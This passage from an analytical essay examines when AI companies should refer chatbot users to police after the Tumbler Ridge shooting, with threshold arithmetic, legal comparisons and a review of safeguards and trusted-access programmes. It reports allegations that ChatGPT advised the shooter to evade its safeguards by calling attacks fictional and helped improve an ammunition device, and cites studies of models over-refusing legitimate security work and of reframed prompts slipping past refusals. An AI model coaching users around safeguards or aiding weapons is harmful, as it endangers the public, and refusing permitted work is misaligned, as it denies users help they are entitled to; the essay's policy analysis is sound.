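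O'Leary's letter of 26 February says that under its current criteria, OpenAI would refer the first account if it discovered the account today. In the spring, the company's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote to the town that he was "deeply sorry" OpenAI hadn't alerted the police.

According to The Canadian Press's *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations* (2026), the magazine Mother Jones reported in September that ChatGPT had advised Van Rootselaar to get around its safeguards by describing mass shootings as fictional or hypothetical. In November, the magazine cited unnamed sources in reporting that ChatGPT had praised a 3D-printed ammunition device she had made and suggested how to improve it. No court has ruled on these claims.

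The conversations may soon be public. OpenAI had asked a federal court in California to keep them sealed, but on 3 December the judge ordered their release on 8 December, except for those about weapons and explosives. British Columbia's attorney general said that OpenAI had refused to share the conversations with the province (Weichel, 2026, *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter’s chat history*). The company is also challenging an order from the province's privacy commissioner to produce documents (The Canadian Press, 2026, *OpenAI challenging B.C. privacy order for details of Tumbler Ridge shooting*).

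To judge the June 2025 decision, we need to know what Van Rootselaar had written by then. The reviewers couldn't have seen what she wrote in the second account after the ban. But if ChatGPT did help her improve a weapon, that was a failure regardless of where the threshold for referrals should be, because refusing such help doesn't require predicting what a user will do.

### Why one missed case can't set the threshold

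Let *p* be the probability that a user is planning an attack, given everything the reviewers know. Let *B* be the benefit of referring someone who is planning one, and *C* the harm of referring someone who isn't. A referral does more good than harm on average when

$$p \times B > (1-p) \times C$$

If the benefit of a correct referral is 500 times the harm of a wrong one, the company should refer anyone with more than about a 1 in 500 chance of planning an attack. If the benefit is only 50 times the harm, the threshold rises to about 1 in 50.

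Tumbler Ridge shows how much a correct referral might be worth, but we can learn very little about *p* from it. To estimate *p*, we would need to know how many other accounts looked equally worrying in June 2025, and OpenAI hasn't published that number. If there were 100 and only Van Rootselaar went on to attack anyone, *p* was about 1%, and at a ratio of 500 OpenAI should have referred all of them. If there were 10,000, *p* was 0.01%, and it should have referred none of them on that evidence.

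A reviewer has to ask how many of the people who give warning signs will attack, whereas people looking back on an attack ask whether the attacker gave any. For example, anyone reviewing the customs list that named Anders Breivik had to ask how many of the people on it would attack.

The benefit also depends on what the police can do. The attack came about eight months after the ban, so OpenAI may have been right in June that no attack was imminent. Officers might have found weapons or arranged help for Van Rootselaar, or they might have talked to her once and closed the case. If the police can prevent only half as many attacks as the company assumed, *B* is half as large and the threshold should be about twice as high.

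OpenAI's promise to refer the same account today therefore doesn't show that its new criteria are right. A company could keep that promise by reporting every user who mentions violence. We also have to judge the criteria by the other accounts they select.

### From a flag to a referral

In April 2026, OpenAI described a four-stage process. Automated systems first flag an account or a conversation. A trained reviewer then reads it in context, including surrounding messages and the user's behaviour over time, and can dismiss the flag, ban the user or pass the case on. If there are signs of serious real-world harm, investigators look more deeply and assess the risk against structured criteria. If they find an imminent and credible risk to others, OpenAI notifies the police.

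Banks also review cases in stages, but their senior investigators can obtain more records about a client, while OpenAI's mainly look for more conversations and consult mental health and behavioural experts.

The main change is to the last stage, where OpenAI looked for credible and imminent planning in June 2025. It now looks for credible and imminent risk, even if the user hasn't stated a target, means or time. O'Leary wrote that OpenAI had begun working with outside experts on the criteria "several months ago", so the change may have started before the shooting.

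To see what such a change can do, suppose 1,000 accounts reach the deeper investigation and 10 of them belong to people planning an attack. Only a few of the 10 state all three details, and a few novelists state them too.

| Criterion | Planners referred | Others referred | Recall among the 10 | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| User states target, means and timing | 2 | 8 | 20% | 20% |
| Reviewers may infer the risk | 6 | 94 | 60% | 6% |

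With the looser criterion, the company finds four more planners but makes 86 more wrong referrals. It should judge the change by those 90 extra referrals, of which 4.4% are correct, rather than by the average of 6%. The change is clearly worth making if the benefit of a correct referral is 500 times the harm of a wrong one, but not if it is only 10 times, because then about 9% of the extra referrals would have to be correct.

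OpenAI has also announced measures that don't require judging a user's intent. Rijo reports that ChatGPT will give everyone less detail about past mass attacks, and will limit the practical information about weapons it gives users it believes are under 18, even if they show no sign of violent intent. It will also be able to end a chat when someone keeps fixating on hurting another person. Like a restriction on a chemical, the first two measures slightly inconvenience many innocent people without accusing any of them.

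### More than 200 referrals

OpenAI has given only one count of its referrals, more than 200 from July to September 2026. Rijo points out that the company didn't break the figure down by country, say how many cases involved threats to specific people, or give a figure for an earlier quarter. It also didn't say how many referrals led to arrests or charges.

The number is tiny compared with ChatGPT's user base, which O'Leary put at "hundreds of millions". If we assume 500 million users, OpenAI referred about one in 2.5 million during the quarter. At that pace, its yearly rate would be far below that of banks:

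| Type of report | Approximate yearly rate |
|---|---|
| Suspicious activity reports by American financial firms | 14,000 per million inhabitants |
| Reports about explosives precursors in one European country | fewer than 10 per million inhabitants |
| OpenAI's referrals for violence | 1.6 per million users |
| OpenAI's child safety reports | 500 per million users |

The first two rates are per inhabitant and the others are per user worldwide, so only very large differences between them are meaningful. Those differences suggest that OpenAI reports people at a far lower rate than banks do, but they don't show whether it reports the right people.

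The number of referrals does limit how many malicious users OpenAI could have found. If 10 users in a million meant harm, as in the million-account example, 500 million users would include 5,000 who did. Even if all 200 referrals were correct and each concerned a different person, they would cover only 4% of those 5,000. But many of the 5,000 might not pose an imminent risk, and OpenAI would then have no reason to refer them under its own criteria.

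The last row of the table comes from OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* page, which lists 126,597 reports to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children in the first half of 2026. Per quarter, that is over 300 times the number of referrals for violence. These reports mostly concern forbidden material, so reviewers don't have to infer intent. One user can be the subject of several reports.

The same page shows that governments seldom ask OpenAI for users' data, with 146 requests for content and 28 emergency requests in those six months. OpenAI then made more than 200 referrals in three months, so it now seems to contact the police in urgent cases much more often than they contact it.

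OpenAI has promised a safety report every six months. The first is due in early 2027 and will cover the second half of 2026. The reports will explain how the company detects and investigates violence, and will include anonymised examples and "relevant data". According to Rijo, OpenAI hasn't committed to publishing the number of bans or a breakdown of referrals by country. Another total still wouldn't show how precise the referrals are unless OpenAI also published the number of cases at each stage and what the police found.

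### The arrest in Brazil

OpenAI says its referrals are helping to disrupt violent plots, and cites two news reports as support. One is about a cyberstalking case in South Palm Beach, Florida. The other is about a 36-year-old farmer in the Brazilian state of Espírito Santo. The authorities accuse him of using ChatGPT over two months to discuss killing his eight-year-old son and attacking police officers.

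Rijo, relying on a news site that cited the BBC, reports that OpenAI gave information about the man to the FBI, which passed it to Brazil's Ministry of Justice. The man spent 54 days in custody before he was released on 13 August with an electronic bracelet and an order not to approach his son. His lawyer denies that he is guilty.

The lawyer also argues that OpenAI gave investigators only the man's messages, without ChatGPT's replies. If so, investigators could be missing important context. "Then I shoot the officer" is more likely to be fiction if it follows a chatbot's offer to continue a story than if it opens the conversation. The replies could also strengthen the case against him, for example if ChatGPT asked whether he was serious and he said yes.

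The arrest shows that a referral can lead local police in another country to act, but not that the man would have attacked anyone. Counting back 54 days from his release puts his arrest around 20 June, so it can't have come from one of the 200-odd referrals in the third quarter. Even two clear successes would reveal little about the other referrals, because a company will choose its best cases.

### Reports like those of banks

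Tim Marple has proposed that chatbot companies file suspicious activity reports, as banks do. This is attractive because a company could report a suspicion without being sure, and people with access to police records would decide what to do.

A searchable collection of reports could help when someone else also warns about the same person. Suppose that one person in 100,000 is planning an attack, and that a report from an AI company and a warning from a school each have a likelihood ratio of 100. With only one of them, the chance that the person is planning an attack is about 0.1%. With both, it is about 9% if the two are independent. They may not be, because a student could have repeated the same angry words to a teacher and a chatbot.

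But old reports are less useful against violence than against money laundering. A detective can search for a launderer's name years after the payments and still recover money or prove a crime. A report about a planned shooting has to reach the right officer before the shooting happens, so the police would need to sort new reports quickly. If OpenAI ran the detector from the million-account example on 500 million users and reported every alert, the police would receive about 500,000 reports, of which 4,500 would be right.

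The legal scholar Robert Diab objects that companies lack the context to judge users and would report too many of them. Companies do lack context, but so do banks, which is partly why banks pass their suspicions to an agency that has more. The lack of context is a better argument against letting a company's judgement lead directly to an arrest than against letting the company report at all.

Whether AI companies would report too many users depends on the penalty for failing to report one and on how many they report now. Italian banks filed more reports after inspections, and the share that authorities rated high-risk hardly changed. AI companies might respond the same way to moderate pressure if they are now missing obvious cases. American banks, which face much larger fines, are a better guide to what would happen if failing to report a single user could cost a company tens of millions of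 dollars.

### An independent body to sort reports

Another proposal would place an independent body between the companies and the police. In child protection, the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children already reviews companies' reports and sends them to law enforcement agencies, as OpenAI explains in a report on child safety. A similar body for violence could combine reports from several companies, employ professional threat assessors and tell the companies which reports were useful.

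It would also keep many innocent people's conversations away from the police. Suppose companies send it 10,000 reports a year, of which 50 are about real plans. If its staff clear 95% of the innocent users and pass on 90% of the real planners, the police receive about 540 cases, 45 of them real. The share of cases that are real rises from 0.5% to about 8%.

A body that screens companies' reports before they reach the police could fail in the same way as bank reporting, because companies would have less reason to check the reports themselves. If companies sent it 100,000 reports, of which 60 were about real plans, it would pass on about 5,050 with the same error rates, and only 54 of those would be real. It would probably do worse, because its staff would have a tenth of the time for each report. Charging companies a fee for each report, as Takáts suggested for banks, would discourage unnecessary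 reports, but it might also discourage companies that already report too little. In an emergency, a company would still have to call the police directly.

### Between a crisis line and the police

The "Between 988 and 911" framework is named after two American telephone numbers, 988 for people in a suicidal or mental health crisis and 911 for the emergency services. A company with only these two options must either leave it to the user to seek help or involve the police. A visit from a mental health team or a call from someone the user trusts would do less damage if the suspicion were wrong. This lowers *C* in the formula above, so the company could reasonably act on weaker evidence.

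OpenAI has some options of this kind. If reviewers see signs of acute distress in a teenager, it can notify parents who have linked their account to the teenager's. In April it also announced a feature that lets adults name a trusted contact. OpenAI designed these options mainly for users who are themselves at risk. When a user threatens others, the parent or trusted contact may be in danger too. The first people to die at Tumbler Ridge were the attacker's mother and brother.

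Milder responses also change a company's incentives. If a company can avoid blame by showing that it did something, it may send a crisis line number to everyone and investigate no one. That would be cheap and mostly harmless, but the police would learn nothing about the few users who needed more than a crisis line.

### The duty to warn

Some people compare AI companies with therapists. In 1969, a student at the University of California told a psychologist that he meant to kill a woman, Tatiana Tarasoff. The psychologist informed the campus police, who questioned the student and let him go. Nobody warned Tarasoff or her family, and he killed her about two months later. In 1976, the California Supreme Court ruled that a therapist who knows, or should know, that a patient poses a serious danger must take reasonable care to protect the intended victim.

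A therapist knows the patient, can ask questions over many sessions and is trained to judge the answers. A chatbot company has hundreds of millions of users it has never met. It also sees many more empty threats than a therapist does, so the same words are weaker evidence of intent. California later limited therapists' liability to cases where a patient makes a serious threat against a reasonably identifiable victim. Applied to chatbots, that limit would be closer to OpenAI's old threshold than to its new one, which doesn't require a user to name a target.

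The case also shows that a correct report can fail to prevent a death. The psychologist told the police, who had to decide whether a calm young man was dangerous and wrongly concluded that he was not.

### What the law requires

The most relevant proposed law is Canada's Bill C-34, the Safe Social Media Act, which the government introduced on 10 June 2026 (Parliament of Canada, *Safe Social Media Act*, 2026). It covers social media and chatbots, and ministers have cited Tumbler Ridge in defending it, but it wouldn't require a chatbot company to report anyone to the police.

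Osler's *Bill C-34 at a glance* (2026), a law firm's summary, describes two main duties relevant to violent users. If a user expresses an intention to do something that could cause death or serious injury, the chatbot must immediately interrupt the conversation and direct the user to a crisis service where a human is available. The company must also publish its criteria, "if any", for notifying the police of a risk of death or serious injury, along with statistics on the notifications it has made. "If any" means that a company could comply without having any such criteria.

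The duty to interrupt could produce many false alarms. In the earlier example, about 500 innocent users in a million typed a threat to start a fire, as did five would-be arsonists. A chatbot that interrupted all of them would be wrong 99% of the time. That error rate is tolerable for an interruption, which takes a minute of the angry tenant's time, but it would be terrible for police visits.

Companies would have good reason to interrupt too often. They could be fined up to 3% of worldwide revenue or $10 million, whichever is greater, for a breach, although they could defend themselves by showing they had taken proper care. The Canadian Civil Liberties Association warns that platforms keen to avoid fines could suppress lawful speech, according to Global News' *Liberals open to amending digital safety bill, minister says*. Fear of fines also leads banks to report weak suspicions.

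The bill could still change. Geist (2026), in *Has the Government Read Its Own Bill?*, criticises it for leaving dozens of key issues to later regulations. By 5 December, the parliamentary committee had one day of public testimony left and planned to consider amendments in the new year, according to MediaPolicy.ca's *The Safe Social Media Act is primed for amendments* (2026).

In the United States, federal law requires online companies to report child sexual abuse material they become aware of, but doesn't require them to look for it. They appear to have no equivalent general duty to report a user who threatens violence. The Stored Communications Act, which limits what companies may reveal about users' messages, allows them to tell the authorities if they believe in good faith that someone is in immediate danger of death or serious injury. California requires operators of companion chatbots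 to have a procedure for responding to users who express suicidal thoughts, including referral to a crisis service. None of these laws specifies how likely an attack must be before a company calls the police.

### Lawsuits and defensive reporting

Lawsuits may put more pressure on companies than these laws do. Survivors and witnesses of the school shooting are suing OpenAI for negligence. British Columbia has also sued the company for failing to notify the authorities (Moon, 2026, *OpenAI faces lawsuit from British Columbia over Tumbler Ridge shooting*). The court hasn't decided whether OpenAI was negligent.

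If such claims succeed, companies could have an even stronger reason than banks to report weak suspicions. A launderer whom a bank misses may never be discovered, but after a mass shooting the police and journalists will look for the attacker's conversations. Suppose a referral costs a company $200 in staff time and a missed attacker would certainly cost it $50 million in damages. If the company considered only cost, it would report anyone with more than a 1 in 250,000 chance of attacking someone. The base rate in the million-account example is higher than that, so the company would report every user, even without a detector.

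No company would go that far, since it would lose its users and the police would stop reading its reports. But the people harmed by a wrong referral have less power to object. An innocent user may never learn who contacted the police, and may have no clear right to sue. In her December ruling, the California judge found that OpenAI hadn't shown that the Stored Communications Act applies to ChatGPT. The ruling concerned sealing documents, but if other courts agree, users couldn't rely on the Act's limits to protect their conversations.

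Lawsuits can also lead companies to make changes other than reporting more users. The judge described ChatGPT's responses to Van Rootselaar as a central issue in the cases. A company can reduce its legal risk from such responses by making its chatbot refuse more reliably, without reporting anyone to the police. And if courts punish companies mainly for ignoring what their reviewers saw, the safest choice may be to review less. Bill C-34 wouldn't prevent companies from doing so, because it doesn't generally require them to search for harmful content.

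So far, defensive reporting by AI companies is a prediction. OpenAI loosened its criteria while under public pressure, but it may have been sensibly correcting for having reported too little. Referrals would rise in either case, so we would also need to know how the quality of the reports changed, which researchers have studied for Italian banks. If referrals doubled and the police found the new ones as useful as the old, OpenAI had probably been reporting too little. It was probably protecting itself if almost none of the new ones were useful.

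### Users who are reported and users who stay silent

A wrong report can do more damage to a chatbot user than to a bank customer, who may lose an account. The chatbot user may face armed officers, a home search or weeks in custody, and relatives or an employer may find out what the user wrote in private. OpenAI lets users appeal a ban, but an appeal can't undo a police visit. Sending the police the whole conversation, including the chatbot's replies, would at least give an innocent user a better chance of clearing up a misunderstanding.

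Reporting users to the police would also deter some people from talking. Someone with violent thoughts might tell a chatbot before telling anyone else, and OpenAI wants ChatGPT to calm such users and direct them to help. If these users expect a visit from the police, they may say nothing or use a service that doesn't monitor them.

Suppose 10 people who would otherwise commit an attack describe their thoughts to a chatbot, which persuades two of them to get help. The company then starts reporting users to the police. It reports 60% of those the chatbot can't persuade, and the police stop a third of those reported.

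| Would-be attackers who stop talking | Attacks the chatbot prevents | Attacks the police prevent | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| No referrals, nobody stops | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Referrals, 2 of 10 stop | 1.6 | 1.3 | 2.9 |
| Referrals, 5 of 10 stop | 1 | 0.8 | 1.8 |

In this example, referrals prevent more attacks if a fifth of the would-be attackers fall silent, but fewer if half do. Nobody has published an estimate of how many users would fall silent, or of how often chatbots talk people out of violence.

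The closest evidence comes from therapists' duty to warn about dangerous patients. The economist Griffin Edwards compared American states that introduced this duty at different times, and estimated in 2014 that mandatory duties increased homicides by about 5%. Patients may have hidden violent thoughts or avoided treatment, and therapists may have avoided asking about them. This is one study, and states that passed these laws may have differed in other ways that affected their homicide rates. The finding also may not apply to chatbots, because people may speak more freely to a chatbot than to a therapist, or forget that anyone could read what they write.

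## How should a conversational intent classifier be designed and tested?

A referral to the police is one of the most damaging things an AI company can do to an innocent user, and few alerts justify one. A classifier should therefore estimate how likely a user is to mean harm, and the company should match its response to that probability. Companies can also rely less on guessing intent by limiting what a chatbot tells all users or by verifying professionals before giving them sensitive help. Developers already use both measures and have published some results. The advice on audits, appeals and police feedback is mostly inference from banking and precursor sales, because nobody seems to have published a test of it on conversations.

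### Match the response to the probability

The comparison that sets a threshold for referrals also works for milder responses. Let *p* be the probability that a flagged user is malicious, *C*₁ the cost of acting against an innocent user and *C*₂ the cost of not acting against a malicious one. Acting is better when *p* × *C*₂ is greater than (1 − *p*) × *C*₁, which rearranges to

$$p > \frac{C_1}{C_1 + C_2}$$

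Suppose *C*₂ is 1,000, in units that only compare one harm with another:

| Response | Cost if the user is innocent | Justified above |
|---|---|---|
| Less detailed answers for a day | 1 | 0.1% |
| Suspending the account during a review | 10 | 1% |
| Referral to the police | 100 | 9.1% |

In the million-account example, a flagged user has a 0.9% chance of being malicious, which justifies only the mildest response. Giving all 1,009 flagged users less detailed answers would do 1,000 units of harm to the innocent ones and prevent 9,000. Referring them all to the police would prevent the same 9,000 units but do 100,000 units of harm to the innocent ones.

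That calculation assumes that both responses fully prevent the harm. If less detailed answers prevented only a tenth of it, *C*₂ would be 100 for that response and the threshold would rise to 1%, just above the probability the alert provides. *C*₁ can also be higher than it looks. For a nurse who runs into the same restriction 20 times a month, it is 20, not 1.

The company should compare responses with each other as well as with doing nothing. If a restriction prevents 300 units of harm and a referral prevents 900, the referral is better than doing nothing when the probability of malicious intent is above 10%, but better than the restriction only when that probability is above about 14%.

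Nobody has measured these costs, and people will disagree about them. Someone who sets *C*₂ at 100,000, because a missed user might kill many people, would refer every alert to the police. People can use the formula and still disagree, but a company that uses it has to state how many innocent people it would report to find one attacker.

A classifier's score depends on the share of malicious examples in its training data, so it may not be the probability used in the formula. Suppose half of the training examples were malicious and the classifier gives a user a score of 0.9. If that score is accurate for the training data, the evidence has a likelihood ratio of 9. At a base rate of 1 in 100,000, the probability that the user is malicious is then about 0.009%.

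Some companies already respond mildly to flagged requests. SecurityWeek reports that when the cybersecurity classifiers on Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 flag a request, an older model automatically takes over in the company's main apps. The user may get a worse answer but isn't accused of anything.

Even mild responses are a nuisance if they are frequent. When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, it said it had deliberately made the safeguards cautious and that harmless requests would sometimes trigger them. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that, in testing, an August update led to about 85% fewer switches to a weaker model on biology questions. Anthropic expected the biggest difference on everyday questions, such as what a lab result means. Many of the earlier switches were therefore probably unnecessary, but the 85% figure doesn't show whether the new version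 misses dangerous requests more often.

A restriction should normally be visible to the user, although visible refusals also help offenders learn what to avoid. Users who don't know about a restriction can't explain that it is a mistake, and may unknowingly rely on a worse answer. Anthropic at first restricted Fable 5's help with developing advanced AI models without telling affected users. It estimated that this would affect about 0.03% of traffic, according to Fortune (2026). It later apologised and made the restriction visible.

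### Add a second review

A second review can turn a weak suspicion into a fairly strong one. Suppose reviewers examine the 1,009 flagged accounts with 90% recall and a false positive rate of 1%:

| | Malicious | Innocent | Precision | Total recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| After the first stage | 9 | about 1,000 | 0.9% | 90% |
| After the second stage | about 8 | about 10 | about 45% | 81% |

The second stage has a likelihood ratio of 90, which raises the odds of malicious intent from 1:111 to about 0.8:1, or a probability of 45%. This is well above the 9.1% threshold for a referral, though more than half of the people referred would still be innocent. For users whom the reviewers clear, the probability falls to about 0.09%, just below the threshold for the mildest response, so the company should lift any restriction on them.

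All this assumes that the two stages make independent errors. Suppose 200 of the 1,000 innocent users are crime writers whose drafts look like real plans, and the reviewers wrongly flag half of them but still only 1% of the other 800. About 108 innocent users would then remain alongside the 8 malicious ones, and precision would be 7%, too low to justify a referral. If the second stage always agreed with the first, precision would stay at 0.9%.

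A company should measure the second stage's false positive rate on the first stage's false alerts. A reviewer who clears 99% of ordinary conversations may clear a much smaller share of those false alerts, because the first stage has already selected the innocent users who look most suspicious.

Using another company's model doesn't guarantee different errors. In *The bitter lesson of misuse detection*, six general models from six companies each caught at least 93% of harmful prompts about physical harm, but none caught more than 30% of harmful requests for expert advice. All six shared this weakness, though the models were old, each category had only about 30 prompts, and the errors were misses, not false alarms.

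The same benchmark suggests that even a second check by the same model can help. Claude 3.7 Sonnet answered up to 30% of the prompts that it correctly classified as harmful when asked to judge them separately.

The two stages are more likely to make different errors if the second uses different evidence, such as the whole conversation or the user's answer to a question. Reviewers could also judge a case before seeing the first stage's score, so that it doesn't influence them. These are reasonable inferences, but they haven't been tested.

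Reviewers also need practice at finding malicious cases. If only 9 of 1,009 accounts are malicious, or about one in 112, reviewers might stop paying attention, as Axelsson feared a security officer would. A company could add invented malicious cases to the queue, much as governments send mystery shoppers to chemical sellers. This would also measure the reviewers' recall, at least for the kinds of cases the testers thought of.

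### Limit the answer, whoever asks

A chatbot can avoid some judgements about intent by withholding dangerous details from all users. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) describes how OpenAI trained GPT-5 to do this.

Earlier models learned to decide from the prompt whether to answer in full or refuse, which made them easy to mislead. For example, o3 fully answered a request for details about igniting a firework material at a distance when it read like an engineering exercise, but refused the same request when it began with "Tell me how". GPT-5 withheld the details even from the engineering version, but suggested safety standards and offered other help.

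The new method first trains the model on examples of three kinds of response: a full answer, a general answer without usable details, and a refusal that suggests alternatives. It then uses reinforcement learning, in which the model tries out answers and training strengthens those that score well. The score is

$$r = h \times s$$

where *h* is how helpful the answer is and *s* is how safe it is, both between 0 and 1. Suppose a detailed but dangerous answer gets 1 for helpfulness and 0 for safety, a bare refusal gets 0.1 and 1, and a safe overview gets 0.6 and 1. Their total scores are 0, 0.1 and 0.6, so the model learns to give the overview.

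OpenAI also changed its policy on what counts as unsafe. The main test is now whether an answer would make a harmful act materially easier, not whether the user seems to be asking for advice on wrongdoing. For example, if a user asks which methods work best for car thieves, the model can give a broad overview of well-known ones.

Yuan and colleagues made two comparisons. One was between o3 and GPT-5, which differ in many other ways. The other was between two versions of a smaller model that differed only in their safety training. Three to five people rated each pair of answers to 2,000 real ChatGPT prompts about illicit behaviour, without knowing which model had written which:

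| Model | Answers rated safe | Rated more helpful than the other model |
|---|---|---|
| Smaller model, trained to refuse | 87% | 30% |
| Smaller model, new method | 90% | 53% |
| o3, trained to refuse | 85% | 32% |
| GPT-5, new method | 90% | 56% |

The new method most clearly improved helpfulness. The smaller models are the fairer comparison, and Yuan and colleagues describe them as equally safe overall. In automated grading on about 9,000 prompts, the new method made the smaller model safer when intent was unclear, but slightly less safe on openly malicious prompts about illicit behaviour.

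GPT-5's remaining failures were usually less serious. On 620 prompts related to biological risks, 15% of its unsafe answers carried a moderate or high risk of harm, compared with 43% of o3's. This is useful evidence that a model can protect people without working out who is asking. But the company that built the models reported these results, an automated grader judged the severity, and the models are more than a year old.

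The method still uses intent when it is obvious. If a user says they want to blow up a building, the model should refuse even general information it would give others. A novelist who writes the same sentence may get an unnecessary refusal, which does little damage.

Even when answers are limited, a user might piece together a dangerous plan from several that are each safe. Limits can also hinder professionals, because a general overview doesn't help a security engineer who has to reproduce an attack to test a repair. Some researchers also want to keep firm refusals. *ALTSTEER* (2026) keeps the distinction between answering and refusing but adds explanations and constructive alternatives to refusals.

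### Verify professionals

Users can tell a chatbot that they are professionals, but such claims are easy to fake. *Defensive Refusal Bias* (Campbell, Kale and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 2,390 prompts from a contest in which students defend computer networks against professional attackers. Every request was legitimate, but the models refused or gave vague answers to 12.2% of them.

Models refused most often where help mattered most, rejecting 44% of requests about making systems more secure and 34% of those about analysing malicious software. They also refused 21.8% of prompts that mentioned the user's authorisation, compared with 11.6% of the others. When the researchers removed those statements from the same requests, the rate fell to 13.7%, so the statements themselves seem to have caused some of the refusals.

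The models date from 2024, and current ones may do better. The data also contain no attackers, so the study can't show whether attackers claim authorisation more often than defenders do. If they do, some suspicion of the claim is sensible. But the study does show that a company shouldn't expect users to clear themselves of suspicion by explaining who they are.

Trusted-access programmes check the claim outside the conversation. Since October 2026, Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* has had three levels:

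| Level | What it allows | Who can apply | User limit | Target for a decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | investigating attacks, analysing malicious software, confirming vulnerabilities | organisations and individuals | none by default | two days |
| Red Team Access | authorised simulated attacks and the tools for them | organisations | 75 | two weeks, currently longer |
| Specialized Access | authorised high-risk tests of critical systems such as power grids | organisations | 25 | none |

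Individuals need a photo ID and may have to take a live selfie. Organisations give their registration details, and those applying for Red Team Access must also provide evidence such as staff qualifications or past test reports. Even after approval, Anthropic prohibits extortion, mass destruction of data and any request with stated malicious intent. It also generally requires participants to let it keep their data so it can look for misuse.

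OpenAI has a similar programme, which *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) illustrates with a request for code that exploits a published software flaw. The ordinary version of GPT-5.5 refused and offered safer ways to check for the flaw. With trusted access, the same model wrote the code but wouldn't use it against a live website. A more permissive model for specialists agreed to do so.

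Both companies also try to stop criminals from taking over approved accounts. Since September 2026, individual members of OpenAI's programme have needed a hardware-backed passkey, a login method much harder to steal than a password, according to Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access*.

In biology, OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑Rosalind for life sciences research* (2026) describes a specialised model available to eligible organisations worldwide through trusted access. For OpenAI's main models, its *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research* asks organisations about themselves and their planned use. OpenAI's *Life Science Research Special Access Program* acknowledges that the standard safeguards can create "high friction" for some researchers doing beneficial work.

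Verification lowers the base rate of attackers among people who get sensitive help, as licensing does for chemical buyers. Suppose 10,000 professionals and 100 attackers apply, and a company approves 95% of the professionals and 5% of the attackers. The share of attackers falls from 1% of applicants to 0.05% of approved users. But the company has turned away 500 professionals, and it still has to monitor approved accounts because five attackers now get more powerful help than before.

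The published results show that the programmes change what users can do. *Anthropic loosens Claude's cyber restrictions for verified defenders* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports a test of Claude Opus 5.5 on ten multistage cyber operations, with five attempts at each. Without special access, the safeguards blocked all 50 attempts at the first prompt. Under Defense Access, they blocked 46 attempts at some point, and the other four succeeded. Many of those blocks may have been correct, because the lowest access level isn't meant for simulated attacks. The test doesn't show how often safeguards interrupt the defensive work that this level allows.

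There is also evidence that vetted access has benefits. Project Glasswing, an earlier Anthropic programme that gave selected organisations access to its strongest models, verified at least 129,000 software flaws, according to The Hacker News' *Anthropic Expands Claude Access for Vetted Cyber Teams* (2026). The organisations would have found some of these anyway, and the total doesn't measure misuse. To judge how well vetting works, we would need to know how many approved users later turned out to be malicious and how many honest applicants the companies rejected. Anthropic said in an earlier description of its programme that it expected to wrongly decline some eligible applicants, but it gave no number.

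Legitimate users have complained about these restrictions. OODA Loop's *How AI guardrails are impeding the work of offensive cybersecurity researchers* reports that they hinder network defenders as well as researchers who test attacks. In InternetUA's *Штучний інтелект все частіше відмовляється допомогти у питаннях кібербезпеки* (2026), a Ukrainian report, professionals complain that even verified users may get a full answer one day and a refusal the next. Some security teams have switched to open models run on their own computers, but attackers can also use those models unmonitored.

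Another objection is that AI companies gain the power to choose which security firms get the best tools. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) reports that organisations spent two months lobbying Anthropic for access to one model. Published criteria and quick decisions reduce this problem, but small firms and independent researchers still find it harder to prove who they are. Anthropic doesn't let individuals apply for its two higher levels.

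Credentials also do not prove good intentions. Anthropic blocked scientists from using Claude in ways that could support biological weapons development, according to CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI for possible biological weapons* (2026). They would have passed a check that only confirmed they were scientists. TechSpot's *Anthropic says it blocked state-sponsored attempts to use Claude for bioweapons research* (2026) mentions at least five cases in which suspected bad actors got around Claude's regional restrictions. Verification works best when it covers the person, the employer and the particular project.

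### How many cases does a test need?

A classifier that raises no false alarms in a test may still raise many in use. Suppose its true false positive rate is *f*. The probability of no false alarms in *n* independent innocent cases is (1 − *f*)ⁿ. To find the highest rate that is still reasonably compatible with a perfect result, set this probability to 5%:

$$(1-f)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad f \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

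If a tester sees no false alarms in 1,000 innocent cases, the 95% upper bound on the false positive rate is about 3/1,000, or 0.3%. The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. *The bitter lesson of misuse detection* reports a false positive rate of "0.0% ± 0.0%" for one product, but the benchmark contained only 990 prompts without disguised attacks, and some of those were harmful. Even a perfect result on 990 harmless prompts would be compatible with about 3,000 false alarms per million.

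By the same formula, showing that the false-alarm rate is below 9 in a million, the target in the million-account example, takes about 333,000 innocent cases with no false alarms. If there is one false alarm, it takes about 527,000. A detector that only just meets the target would almost always fail the 333,000-case test, because it would raise three false alarms on average. Even a detector with a true rate of 1 in a million would have only a 72% chance of passing.

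These cases have to be independent and of the right kind. If the company wants a rate per account, 333,000 messages from 1,000 people aren't enough. The average can also hide a problem in a small group. If 1% of accounts belong to crime writers, a test of 333,000 accounts includes only about 3,330 of theirs, so even a perfect result shows only that their false positive rate is below about 0.09%.

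A company can run the classifier on a random sample of real accounts and investigate only those it flags, rather than checking all 333,000 accounts by hand. Since almost everyone is innocent, the share of accounts flagged is close to an upper limit on the false positive rate. The company could publish this share without deciding whether any particular user was guilty.

Recall is harder to measure because the company needs examples of real malicious users, and adding thousands of innocent cases doesn't help. If a detector catches 9 of 10 malicious users, the best estimate of its recall is 90%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 55% to nearly 100%. Catching 29 of 29 would show that recall is above 90%, provided the cases resemble future offenders.

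### Check what the classifier missed

A company that investigates only alerts can't find out whom it missed. It should also audit some unflagged accounts, mostly ones that came close to triggering an alert.

Suppose a service has 500 million users and its classifier misses 500 of the 5,000 malicious ones. Auditing 10,000 random unflagged accounts would find an average of 0.01 missed users. But if 300 of the missed users are among the million accounts that scored just below the threshold, auditing 10,000 random accounts from that group would find an average of three. Multiplying the number found by 100 would give a rough estimate of how many malicious users the classifier missed in that group.

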